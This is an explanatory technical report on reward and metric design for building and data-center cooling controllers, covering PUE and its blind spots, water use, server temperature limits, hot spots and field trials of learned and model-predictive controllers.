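Goldfeder and colleagues trained a SAC agent that scored 8% better on this reward than the building's existing program. It cut electricity use and total carbon emissions but burned more gas, an increase that the total doesn't show. They warn against a combined weight of 0.6 or more on cost and carbon, which the default exceeds. In their experiments, such weights could lead the agent to lower the hot-water temperature. The zones then needed more air to make up the missing heat, and the fans later used much more electricity.

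*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulator with a different reward. The reward's comfort penalty has no upper limit and grows with the square of the deviation beyond 5 K. The best possible reward is zero, and in one 30-day run of 8,640 steps the controller reached it 95 times, always with the building empty and the plant idle.

### The lowest reachable cost

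Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, tested the default 3C reward on a simulated two-story office in Mountain View, California. The controller sets the temperatures of the supply air and the hot water every five minutes. With both temperatures held at their minimum all day, the building cost $35.51 to run. Electricity made up $35.44 of this, mainly for fans and pumps that the controller cannot switch off. At local prices, that electricity cost corresponds to a steady 7 to 9 kW.

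| Policy | Cost per day | CO₂ per day |
|---|---|---|
| Existing schedule | $41.27 | 22.82 kg |
| SAC, starting from the schedule's records | $37.18 | 20.42 kg |
| SAC, learning only from its own experience | $35.57 | 19.76 kg |
| Both temperatures at minimum | $35.51 | 19.55 kg |

None of these policies broke a comfort limit. The schedule heated the water to 77 °C in occupied hours, although 37 °C was enough. An agent that began with 1,440 records from this schedule learned to favor high temperatures. Its cost was $1.67 above the minimum, and Li and Zhang attribute $1.61 of that difference to those records.

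They call $35.51 the energy floor because they assume that the lowest settings use the least energy. The fan effect that Goldfeder and colleagues describe could make this assumption false in colder weather. It seems to hold on the day tested, since no agent with the same temperature limits found a cheaper policy.

That day was in July, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C, and the building stayed comfortable without active heating. The policy with the lowest cost also emitted the least, so the experiment shows little about how to choose between cost and emissions. Lowering the comfort weight to 0.05 and raising the cost weight to 0.55 barely changed the result. Li and Zhang expect a higher floor, and more room for better algorithms, in cold climates.

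They also found that the simulator applied its own discount factor of 0.9 on top of the algorithm's 0.99. The product, 0.891, shortens the planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. A penalty one hour ahead then counts for a quarter of its size, and one four hours ahead for 0.4%. Since discomfort in an empty building carries no penalty, the agent gains almost nothing by storing heat overnight for the morning. Correcting the discount and doubling the comfort weight made the agent preheat, which raised the cost to $38.49 on a day that needed no preheating.

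### Training on one goal and scoring the others

Training a controller on one goal and scoring it on the others should show how far the goals conflict. In *PIRS*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) did this for five simulated homes with batteries, using the grid indicators of the CityLearn test framework. A SAC agent rewarded only for low electricity use consumed 20% more electricity than the rule-based controller, with 35% higher cost, 26% higher emissions and a 46% higher daily peak. All the agents trained for under six simulated years and had higher cost and emissions than the rule-based controller. The results are therefore better evidence of the effects of short training than of conflict between the goals.

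An optimizer gives a clearer test because it does not have to learn its objective. *Carbon-aware Market Participation for Building Energy Management Systems* (Cho, Chehade and colleagues, 2026) simulates a building that schedules its grid purchases, storage and flexible demand, using data from PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States. Modest carbon prices, applied to marginal intensity, cut emissions by 22.5% and raised cost by 1.7%. Emissions can fall this much at little extra cost when hours with similar prices differ widely in carbon intensity. In the invented house, the prices are too far apart for a modest carbon price to have much effect.

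### Trials with changing prices

Most field evidence is about cost. In *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) used model predictive control (MPC) to run a water heater in an occupied house. The controller forecast hot-water use from 30 days of records and heated the tank before large draws. Average energy costs were 23% lower under time-of-use prices and 28% lower under hourly prices than with a standard controller. But the standard controller ran a different heater that had backup heating elements, so the saving isn't due to timing alone.

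The effects of lower energy use and better timing are easier to separate in a laboratory experiment that Reyes Premer and colleagues review. Its controller followed Austrian day-ahead prices and cut energy use by 11.4% and cost by 24.0%, compared with keeping the water constantly hot. Better timing therefore lowered the average price per kilowatt-hour by about 14%. They review three earlier experiments on heat-pump water heaters and describe none of them as following carbon intensity. They list the controllers that target emissions among the simulation studies.

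Trials that control only part of a building can overstate energy savings. According to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), only 34 of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings involved control of the whole building. Some of the others report savings for the controlled zones alone. When a controlled zone receives less heating, it can draw heat from neighboring zones, and these figures omit the extra energy those neighbors use.

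### Who chooses among the goals

Goldfeder and colleagues describe the 3C weights as operator preferences, which in practice leaves the choice to the building's owner or manager. Tenants usually influence it only through the thermostat and complaints. If the rent includes energy, the owner gains from every saving, even one that makes tenants uncomfortable. An owner whose tenants pay for energy has less reason to save it.

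Utilities set prices, usually under a regulator's supervision, and so determine what a cost-minimizing controller does. Regulators can also change how control policies rank without changing the controllers. Chapin and colleagues suggest carbon prices, tariffs that follow emission factors, and demand-response programs aimed at emissions. Demand-response programs pay customers to change their consumption when the grid needs it, but utilities usually call for this when supply is short, not when emissions are high.

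Some utilities control customers' equipment directly. In a program with 191 customers, the utility raised water-heater temperatures in off-peak hours and lowered them at peak times. About 40% of the customers reported cold water and two withdrew over comfort, yet 80% said they were satisfied, mainly because they were paid and felt they were helping the grid.

Payments can also reward behavior that the utility does not want. Many demand-response programs pay customers for reducing consumption below their usual level, or baseline. Chapin and colleagues argue that in California this encourages customers to use more power in peak hours outside demand-response events, because a higher baseline brings a larger payment. A learned controller whose reward is payments minus the electricity bill could learn the same strategy and add load when demand on the grid is highest.

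## Power usage effectiveness and what it leaves out

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data-center industry's main efficiency measure, is the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. It can mislead because a site can improve its PUE while using more electricity. The cooling system that Google announced in 2016 learned to lower PUE.

### How operators measure PUE

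PUE is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment draws:

PUE = E_total / E_IT = 1 + E_overhead / E_IT.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing (IT) equipment, which includes servers, storage and network switches. The rest is overhead, mainly cooling and power-conversion losses. At a PUE of 1.30, each kilowatt-hour for computing comes with another 0.30 kWh of overhead, and the lowest possible value is 1. The Green Grid, an industry association, introduced the metric in 2007. Its strict definition uses a full year of data, since a site that cools itself with outdoor air would have a lower PUE in winter.

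PUE depends on where the operator meters the computing energy. Electricity reaches the servers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which covers power cuts, and then through power distribution units (PDUs), and each stage loses some of it. The international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, has three measurement categories. According to RiT Tech's *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, the basic category uses the UPS output, the intermediate one the PDU output, and the advanced one the input of the computing equipment. Suppose a site draws 1,300 kW, of which 1,000 kW reaches the servers and 20 kW is lost between the UPS and the servers. Its PUE is 1.30 when metered at the servers but 1.27 when metered at the UPS, because the lost 20 kW then counts as computing.

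ISO (2026) published a second edition of the standard in January. It adds requirements for energy that operators cannot measure and a version of PUE for buildings that only partly serve as data centers. It sets no target value, and its introduction calls for a wider set of metrics to judge a data center as a whole.

### What Google reported in 2016

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings to operators. One group of neural networks learned from sensor records to predict average future PUE. Two more groups predicted the site's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit.

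Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, which they equated to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. The two figures are consistent if cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead, since 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15. At a site with 1,000 kW of computing load and 300 kW of overhead, a 15% cut in overhead saves 45 kW, which lowers PUE from 1.30 to about 1.26 and total consumption by 3.5%.

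Some press reports turned this into a much larger claim. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% reduction in overall energy use, which would require eliminating 65% of the overhead at the example site. Tom's Hardware's *Google Slashes Data Center Cooling Costs By 40 Percent* reported a 15% reduction in PUE itself, which is impossible at any site with a PUE below about 1.18 because PUE cannot be less than 1.

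The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when operators turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. Comparing hours within a day controls fairly well for weather and computing load, but it can't show how the saving varies over a year. Evans and Gao described the 40% reduction as consistent, but also as "up to" 40%.

### Energy per ton of cooling

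In 2018 Google let a successor system control cooling directly, within limits that its operators had written. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, reported its performance in kilowatts per ton (kW/ton), the electric power a plant uses per ton of cooling. A ton of cooling is 3.517 kW of heat removed. A plant that draws 180 kW to deliver 300 tons runs at 0.60 kW/ton.

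The system improved on the historical kW/ton by 12% at launch and by around 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and Gasparik and colleagues did not explain whether they adjusted for weather, although cool weather improves a plant's kW/ton. The 30% also can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016, which was a cut in cooling energy and, unlike kW/ton, was not measured relative to the amount of heat removed.

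A plant's kW/ton, its power draw divided by the cooling it delivers, can improve when some of that cooling is unnecessary. Suppose air handlers run their fans faster than needed, which adds heat to the air, and the coils condense moisture that could have stayed in it. If this raises the cooling delivered from 300 to 330 tons and the plant's power draw from 180 to 190 kW, kW/ton improves from 0.60 to 0.58.

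PUE would reflect that waste, since the extra 10 kW adds to the overhead. But PUE counts all heat from computing equipment as heat the site had to remove, including heat from idle servers. Like Luo and colleagues' controller, the 2018 controller minimized predicted energy consumption, so it had less to gain from exploiting either ratio.

### When warmer air improves the ratio

If a controller cannot affect the computing load, lowering PUE and lowering total energy are the same goal. The two goals can differ when the controller changes the air temperature, because the fans inside servers speed up as the incoming air warms, and the meter counts their electricity as computing.

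At the example site, a controller that raises the air temperature saves 25 kW of cooling power, and the server fans draw 30 kW more:

| | Computing load | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler air | 1,000 kW | 300 kW | 1,300 kW | 1.30 |
| Warmer air | 1,030 kW | 275 kW | 1,305 kW | 1.27 |

PUE improves even though the site uses 5 kW more, because the ratio improves whenever the overhead shrinks relative to the computing load, which here includes the 30 kW of extra fan power. With that increase, PUE would have improved even if the overhead had risen by up to 9 kW, but total consumption falls only if the overhead drops by more than 30 kW.

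Fan power grows with roughly the cube of fan speed. AIwire (2012), reporting on a Green Grid paper, wrote that some servers need up to 2.5 times as much airflow in warmer air as they do at 20 °C, which by the cube rule means more than 15 times the fan power. The Green Grid knew that the extra fan power lowers PUE and advised operators not to use it to manipulate the figure.

Energy Star's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives a more extreme example. An operator raises the air temperature from 79 to 84 °F (26 to 29 °C), which cuts cooling energy by 10% but raises computing energy by 20%. The site's total energy use rises by 80,000 kWh, or 8%. If cooling is the only overhead, these figures imply that PUE falls from 1.67 to 1.50. A 20% rise is large for 3 °C, and Energy Star does not attribute it to a measured site.

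Raising the temperature of an overcooled hall saves energy. Energy Star estimates savings of up to 4% of cooling costs per degree within the range that ASHRAE recommends, 64 to 81 °F. In older measurements reported in Dell's *Data Center Operating Temperature*, computing and cooling together used the least energy at 24 to 27 °C. A controller trained on total energy would stop warming the air near that range, whereas one trained on PUE would continue until it reached a temperature limit. Neither measure includes the effect of warmer air on how long servers last.

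### Water evaporated to save electricity

PUE, like the chiller-plant reward of Luo and colleagues, leaves out the water that cooling towers evaporate. Operators track it with water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = liters of water used on site / kWh of computing energy.

Operators can count either the water they withdraw or the water they consume, meaning the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return to the local supply. A 2026 white paper, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no figure for water usage effectiveness (WUE). Those that do seldom separate drinking water from recycled wastewater. The study also found that Amazon Web Services, which funded it, had the lowest WUE of the companies that reported one. The researchers state that they kept editorial control.

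Data centers in the European Union use an average of about 0.58 liters of water per kWh of computing energy, according to Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) in *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI*. At that rate, a site with 1,000 kW of computing load uses about 5 million liters a year. Data centers can also account for a large share of local water use. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion liters) in 2021, 29% of the city's consumption.

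Including water at its market price in the controller's objective may change little. Evaporating one liter removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. Suppose, using invented figures, that rejecting the same heat without evaporation would take 0.1 kWh more electricity per kilowatt-hour of heat, and that water costs $3 per 1,000 liters. Evaporating the liter then saves 0.068 kWh, worth about one cent at $0.15 per kWh, and uses 0.3 cents of water, so a controller that minimizes cost will evaporate it. It would stop only if water cost more than about $10 per 1,000 liters. An operator in a dry region who wants less evaporation would have to give water a higher price in the objective than the utility charges, or limit its use.

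Saving water on site can also shift water consumption to power stations, which WUE leaves out. WUE has the same denominator as PUE, so it improves in the server-fan example even if the site uses the same amount of water.

### Meta's airflow controller

Meta cools most of its data centers with outdoor air. When the air is too hot or too dry, a misting chamber evaporates water into it, and fans push the air down into the server hall. Operators keep the air between 18 and 30 °C and between 13 and 80% relative humidity. Within these fixed limits, the controller sets only how much air the fans supply, which determines the fans' electricity use and, on hot or dry days, how much air needs water.

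Meta did not let the controller experiment on a live site. It trained the policy in a physics-based simulator of the building:

1. Start from a real past state of the data center.
2. Try many airflow settings and have the simulator predict the next state and the reward for each.
3. Keep the settings with the best rewards, and train the policy to reproduce them.

Meta describes the reward in terms of energy or water efficiency but gives no formula or relative weights. The design also aims to limit how much the air warms in the cold aisle, where servers draw in air, or to keep the pressure there higher than behind the servers. Either condition limits how much hot exhaust flows back to the inlets.

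In a pilot that began in one region in 2021, the policy cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged across weather conditions. Temperatures stayed within their limits. Energy and water use both fell because supplying less air saves fan power and, in hot or dry weather, water.

The 20% saving applies to one group of fans. If they drew 50 kW at the example site, the saving would be 10 kW, or 0.8% of total consumption. Meta did not report how server power changed. The simulator receives the computing load as an input, so it cannot predict whether servers would speed up their own fans when the building supplies less air. The pressure condition makes such a speed-up less likely, since higher pressure in front of the servers helps push air through them.

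### Idle servers, carbon and reused heat

Switching off idle servers can make PUE worse, because some of the overhead is fixed and is then divided by a smaller computing load. If the example site switches off machines drawing 200 kW and the overhead falls only from 300 to 270 kW, total power drops from 1,300 to 1,070 kW while PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.34.

More efficient servers can also raise PUE. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* (Patterson, Poole and colleagues, 2013) compares two hypothetical sites, each with 10,000 servers doing the same work. Better fans, power supplies and voltage regulators cut each server's draw from 330 to 266 W. Site power fell from 5.3 to 4.66 MW, but PUE rose from 1.6 to 1.74 because the paper assumes that the cooling plant used as much power as before. A real plant would use somewhat less. Patterson and colleagues see no flaw in this,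 since PUE measures the infrastructure and new servers change the baseline. That reasoning works for an engineer tracking a cooling plant, but a controller trained to minimize PUE that can also move computing jobs between servers would learn to keep idle machines running.

PUE also leaves out the carbon intensity of the electricity. A site with a PUE of 1.1 on a grid that emits 700 g of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour causes 770 g of emissions for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while a site with a PUE of 1.5 on a 100 g grid causes 150 g. A separate ratio, carbon usage effectiveness, divides emissions by computing energy. According to the data-center consultancy Uptime Institute (2026), more than half of operators track water use but only a minority track carbon.

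Sending heat to nearby homes or factories may replace fuel there, but it doesn't lower a data center's PUE. A separate metric, the energy reuse factor, measures this reuse. The 2026 standard adds a requirement for the electricity used to export heat. If electricity for the export pumps counts toward the total, supplying a heating network slightly raises the site's PUE.

### Current levels and reporting rules

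Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found an average PUE of 1.52 among 644 respondents in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 and has changed little in the past seven years. Almost a quarter of respondents work at sites averaging below 1.3. Operators report these figures themselves, and the average gives large and small sites equal weight. When Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weighted sites by capacity, the average was 1.36. Donnellan and colleagues recommend using PUE to track one site over time or spot trends in large samples, rather than to compare individual sites, because climate and required reliability differ too much between them.

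The EU's recast Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-center operators to report PUE and WUE. In the scheme's initial findings, PUE averages 1.36 overall and 1.21 for sites above 10 MW. Onitiu and colleagues argue that reporting these ratios encourages operators to build larger facilities, which score better but put more strain on local grids and water supplies. A company that replaces 10 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.4 with 50 MW at 1.2 reports an improvement while its power consumption grows from 14 to 60 MW.

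Large sites have lower PUE, which fits the argument of Onitiu and colleagues but does not show that reporting rules cause the expansion. Demand for AI computing would probably drive it anyway. Onitiu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a schematic graph and acknowledge the lack of public data on it. They propose that operators disclose the trade-offs behind their PUE and WUE, that regulators compare improvements with a baseline that includes local water stress, and that both monitor whether gains shrink or reverse over time.

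### Liquid cooling

AI servers now produce more heat than air can easily remove, so operators increasingly pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated this method in 57 cities. Liquid cooling used 25–56% less energy than air cooling at typical temperatures, and the best PUE was 1.07 to 1.08. The saving fell to 22–39% when they compared each system at a temperature warm enough to run almost all year without chillers.

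Warmer water saves cooling energy but makes chips draw more power, because more current leaks through their transistors. With evaporative cooling, the sum of server and cooling energy was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. In each city, the cooling part of PUE kept improving above that temperature. This is the same problem as with server fans, but in a system with few fans. The result depends on experimental data from current graphics chips, and Zhang and colleagues expect better chip cooling to weaken the effect.

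Liquid cooling can sometimes save electricity without using more water. Dry coolers, which evaporate no water, had a lower PUE than cooling towers in 76% of the simulated combinations of climate and water temperature, in a model that ran the towers' spray pumps continuously. Starting the spray at an outdoor temperature of 20 °C instead of 1 °C reduced the towers' median water usage effectiveness (WUE) from 1.21 to 0.37 L/kWh.

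PUE also understates the savings from switching from air to liquid cooling. Suppose the example site removes server fans that drew 60 kW, and its overhead falls from 300 to 282 kW. Total consumption drops by 6%, from 1,300 to 1,222 kW, but PUE stays at 1.30 because the fans counted as computing load, which shrank in the same proportion as the overhead.

### Proposed replacements

Patterson and colleagues proposed total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), a ratio that does not change when fans move in or out of the servers. It divides a site's total energy by the energy that reaches the processors, memory and other computing components, not counting the energy used by server fans and power conversion. For the Jaguar supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they multiplied the building's PUE of 1.25 by a similar ratio of 1.49 for the machine itself and got a TUE of 1.86. Jaguar had no meters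 inside the machine, so they estimated some of the losses there from other manufacturers' data. Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* recommends TUE for liquid-cooled sites.

Another ratio, compute power efficiency (CPE), appears in *How Can Datacenters Join the Smart Grid to Address the Climate Crisis?* (2021). It is the utilization of the computing equipment divided by PUE. Higher values are better, and idle servers lower the ratio.

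The next table applies all three to the example site, which does the same work in each case. It assumes that 100 of the 1,000 kW goes to server fans and power conversion, and that utilization starts at 40%.

| Change | Total power | PUE | TUE | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 kW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 0.31 |
| Warmer air, server fans draw 30 kW more | 1,305 kW | 1.27 | 1.45 | 0.32 |
| Warmer liquid, chips draw 30 kW more | 1,305 kW | 1.27 | 1.40 | 0.32 |
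| Idle servers switched off | 1,070 kW | 1.34 | 1.49 | 0.37 |

TUE correctly gets worse in the server-fan case, but it improves when the chips waste the power, so it would mislead an operator about the coolant temperatures that Zhang and colleagues studied. CPE is the only one of the three that improves when the idle servers are turned off, but it also improves in both cases where consumption rises.

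A measure of useful work per unit of energy would rank all four correctly. Rodriguez argues for such a measure in *Dial It In*, published by the chip maker NVIDIA, which would benefit from a measure that credits faster chips. Such a measure is difficult to define because a web search, a weather simulation and a training run have no common unit of work, as Patterson and colleagues also point out.

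A controller doesn't need such a unit because it only compares its own possible actions on the same computing jobs. Its reward can be the negative of the site's total power, including the servers, with a separate penalty or limit for water use. But it then has to learn how server power responds to temperature and airflow, which a simulator like Meta's does not model.

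## Server temperature, hot spots and machinery wear

A reward based on total site power still leaves out equipment damage that appears months or years later. Servers may fail sooner in warmer air, and cooling machinery wears out sooner if a controller keeps switching it. Designers usually protect the servers with a temperature limit and the machinery with rules on switching.

### Recommended and allowable temperatures

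ASHRAE publishes a recommended and an allowable temperature range for the air entering a server. D-Central's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* gives the recommended range as 18–27 °C for all equipment. The allowable range depends on the equipment class: 15–32 °C for A1 (enterprise servers), 10–35 °C for A2 (volume servers) and 5–40 °C for A3. Mission Critical's *Things Are Getting Hotter* gives 45 °C as the highest limit for any class. Most data-center hardware is A1 or A2, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*.

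Manufacturers test servers across the allowable range, but a server in that range may switch on power and heat management, which can slow it down. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines*, written with two ASHRAE subcommittee chairs, explains that the recommended range accounts for reliability, noise and server power, and leaves a buffer for brief temperature rises after a cooling failure. A controller that minimizes energy with 32 °C as its only limit would run near 32 °C whenever warmer air saved energy, using up the buffer.

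Operators can estimate the effect on failures with ASHRAE's x-factor, the failure rate at a given inlet temperature divided by the rate at 20 °C. ASHRAE Journal (2023) gives these values for volume servers that run continuously at one temperature:

| Inlet temperature | Average x-factor | Lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 °C | 1.00 | 0.88–1.14 |
| 27.5 °C | 1.34 | 1.12–1.54 |
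| 30 °C | 1.42 | 1.19–1.63 |
| 35 °C | 1.55 | 1.35–1.74 |
| 40 °C | 1.66 | 1.51–1.81 |

How much a 34% increase matters depends on how often servers already fail. If 3% of 1,000 servers fail each year at 20 °C, the table implies about ten more failures a year at 27.5 °C. If the warmer air saves a net 10 kW, worth about $13,000 a year at $0.15 per kWh, it saves money overall as long as each extra failure costs less than about $1,300. Mission Critical's *The Impact of Expanded ASHRAE Ranges* gives a much lower estimate, perhaps one extra failure a year among 1,000 servers.

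Berkeley Lab's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* (2015) applies the x-factor to a Chicago site that cools without compressors and lets the air temperature vary. The site's estimated failure rate over a year is almost the same as at a constant 20 °C, because cold hours offset warm ones. For example, half a year at 15 °C and half at 27.5 °C gives an average factor of 1.03. The calculation assumes that temperature swings do not themselves cause failures.

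### Failures in real data centers

Engineers often assume that failure rates double with every 10 to 15 °C increase in temperature, a rule derived from the Arrhenius equation for the speed of chemical reactions. El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues (2012), in *Temperature Management in Data Centers*, tested this rule on records from Google, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Canadian computing consortium SciNet. Google's disk-replacement records covered about 270,000 drives in 19 data centers between 2007 and 2009.

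Below 50 °C inside the drive, failures rose roughly linearly with temperature and more slowly than the doubling rule predicts. El-Sayed and colleagues call the increase per degree small. Their fitted slopes for ten combinations of drive model and data center range from a 5% fall to a 10% rise per degree, relative to the average failure rate, with a median rise of about 2%. At that median, 10 °C of warming adds about 20% to disk failures. ASHRAE's factor for whole servers rises by 42% between 20 and 30 °C, and the doubling rule gives a rise of 59 to 100% for the same warming.

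Latent sector errors, which make part of a disk unreadable, were more sensitive to heat. Their rate showed no clear increase with temperature in half of the ten combinations the team studied, but in the other half it rose by 5 to 10% of its average per degree. The team thought that warming a data center by ten degrees or more would probably justify extra protection against data loss. They found no evidence that higher temperatures caused more memory failures or server outages.

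Temperature swings were more consistently linked to errors and outages than average temperature was. Sector errors increased with temperature variability in all ten combinations. In one Los Alamos cluster, the half of the servers with more variable temperatures had significantly more outages, while the hotter and cooler halves did not differ. These are correlations, and an erratic workload also makes a server's temperature vary more, so the workload could be the cause. But a controller that cools heavily when electricity is cheap and lightly when it is expensive would produce such swings, and an upper temperature limit would not prevent them.

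In 2008, Intel tested servers in warm, variable air, according to DCD's *Why aren't data centers hotter*. For ten months, 450 servers ran on unfiltered outdoor air between 18 and 33 °C while another 450 ran in conventional air conditioning. The outdoor-air group saved 67% of the power, and its failure rate was "two percent more" than the other group's. If that means two percentage points, nine more servers failed. The test can't separate the effects of temperature, dust and humidity.

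All of this hardware is more than fifteen years old, so the records provide little evidence about current AI servers, whose components differ and run much hotter.

### Hot spots and sensor placement

A controller can hold a room's average temperature at a safe level while some servers overheat. El-Sayed and colleagues found that the hottest 1% of disks or servers ran at least 8 to 10 °C above the median in every data center for which they had data. If inlet temperatures vary as much, 1% of the servers in a hall with a median of 25 °C take in air at 33 °C or more, which is above the A1 limit.

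Uneven airflow is one cause of hot spots. In a hall with a raised floor, cold air comes up through perforated tiles, and cables under the floor can block some of its paths, as *Runtime data center temperature prediction using Grammatical Evolution techniques* (2022) describes. If nothing separates the cold aisles from the hot ones, exhaust air can also flow back to the server inlets.

The designer has to decide how to combine the sensors in an aisle into the number that the limit applies to. Suppose five sensors share a limit of 27 °C:

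| Readings (°C) | Average | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 25, 25, 33 (real hot spot) | 26.2 | 25 | 33 |
| 24, 24, 25, 25, 80 (faulty sensor) | 35.6 | 25 | 80 |

Averaging the temperature readings in an aisle hides a hot spot, and a faulty sensor skews the result. A faulty sensor doesn't skew the median, but the median also hides the hot spot. The highest reading shows the hot spot, but a faulty sensor that reads too high would make the controller overcool the whole aisle until someone replaced it.

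Sensor location also matters. Some data centers control the temperature of the air leaving the cooling units and others the temperature of the air returning to them, but neither is the temperature at a server's inlet. In the Los Alamos cluster, the top of a rack was 4 °C hotter than the bottom. With that difference, the air at the top can reach 31 °C while a sensor at the bottom stays within a 27 °C limit.

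A learned controller can also adapt to sensor errors. At one of the plants run by Luo and colleagues, the supply water limit was 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured by a sensor on the shared pipe. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the shared sensor measured 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the shared reading at the limit and saved energy. If the shared sensor had been faulty instead, the water would have been 2 °F too warm and the logs would have shown no violation.

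Heat can slow a server without breaking it. El-Sayed and colleagues tested disks in a test chamber, and some lost speed once the surrounding air reached 40 °C. The loss in simple read and write tests was usually 5 to 10%, but it was as high as 30%. Few data centers are that warm on average, though their hot spots might be. A reward based only on energy use would not account for this slowdown.

### Time to overheating

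If cooling fails, the time before servers reach their limit is

time = (limit − starting temperature) / warming rate.

If the air warms by 1 °C a minute after cooling fails, a room at 22 °C takes 10 minutes to reach 32 °C, and a room at 27 °C takes 5. In the warmer room, a rack that is 4 °C hotter than the sensor starts at 31 °C and reaches 32 °C in one minute. Operators use this time to start backup cooling or shut servers down cleanly.

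Real rooms can warm faster. IBM's *Effectively applying the expanded ASHRAE guidelines in your data center* charts how long a room takes to warm from the recommended range to the A2 and A3 limits after an air handler fails, for equipment drawing 150 to 300 watts per square foot. The chart's time scale ends at 350 seconds. A room that warmed from 27 °C to the A2 limit of 35 °C in that time would warm by almost 1.4 °C a minute.

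A controller that learns from ordinary operation saves energy every day by running the room warm and may never experience a cooling failure, so nothing in its training rewards keeping the room cooler in case one happens. The designer can instead set the operating limit low enough to give staff time to respond. If staff need eight minutes, the air warms by 1 °C a minute and it must not exceed 32 °C, the room should stay at or below 24 °C. This operating limit has to fall as operators install denser equipment, because the air then warms faster.

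### A learned controller on a server floor

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) controlled the fans and water valves of many dozens of air handlers on a Google server floor. Previously, each handler had its own PID controller, which regulated the temperature of the air leaving it. The temperature in the cold aisle matters more, but it responds slowly and depends on several handlers. Because the PID controllers worked independently, some handlers could do little while others ran at full capacity, and a separate program had to rebalance them.

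The new controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. It also regulated the air pressure difference between the hot and cold aisles, to reduce the work of the servers' own fans. Every 30 seconds it chose settings for all the handlers together, minimizing

Σ q·(x − x_set)² + Σ r·(u − u_min)²,

where x is a temperature or pressure, x_set its target, u a fan speed or valve opening, u_min the lowest permitted value of u, and q and r are weights. Each fan and valve also had a fixed range that the controller could not leave.

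The targets for temperature and pressure were therefore soft, and because the penalties are squared, an operator with a firm limit has to set the target below it. The formula also penalizes being too cold as much as being too warm. For x, the team used the median of each local group of sensors, which protects against failed sensors but has the weakness shown in the five-sensor example.

Lazic and colleagues fitted their controller's model of the room to three hours of data. During those hours, each fan speed and valve opening changed by a random amount at each step, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The model is linear and predicts each reading from the last two and a half minutes of nearby readings and commands.

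They then compared this model with two others, running each for about a day. One used a week of records from the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The other used three hours of data in which the controller had always taken the action that looked best at the time. When temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost of fan power and water was 110.2 with the exploration data, 117.9 with the old records and 140.4 with the data from best-looking actions.

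The 6.5% advantage over the old records is uncertain. The two costs over the whole day were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6), although the old records led to larger temperature and pressure errors. The controller with the worst result also received somewhat warmer water, which makes cooling harder.

Lazic and colleagues report that their controller was more efficient than the PID controllers, in part because they could operate it at less conservative setpoints. Some of the saving therefore came from running closer to the temperature limit. This leaves less time before servers overheat, but the cost formula did not account for that or for any effect on server failures.

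### Warm water for AI servers

Some racks now produce too much heat for ASHRAE's ordinary air-cooled classes. In 2021 ASHRAE added a class for dense air-cooled servers because some needed conditions outside its existing classes, according to Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2024). It has since added classes for liquid cooling. The general 27 °C limit may therefore be the wrong one for a controller to use in an AI hall.

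*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compared two simulators on servers cooled with 45 °C water, which is warm enough for outdoor fans to reject the heat without a chiller. EnergyPlus, which many of the building studies above used, assumes that the water is always at its setpoint, while Modelica models the controller that adjusts the fans. When the computing load changed abruptly at midnight, the Modelica plant briefly overcooled the water and took up to seven minutes to return to within 0.1 °C of the setpoint. EnergyPlus showed no change in water temperature.

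A controller trained in EnergyPlus would therefore get no penalty for temperature swings after sudden changes in load. The simulated load changed level on only 31 days of the year, whereas large AI jobs can start and stop many times a day. The study simulated the cooling plant and did not measure chip failures.

Liquid cooling can have hot spots too. Water flowing at 2.4 liters per second warms by about 10 °C as it removes 100 kW, so water that enters a rack at 45 °C leaves at about 55 °C. If a partial blockage halves the flow, the water leaves at about 65 °C, while the supply sensor still reads 45 °C. A limit on supply temperature would not catch this, so each rack needs its own limit on flow or outlet temperature.

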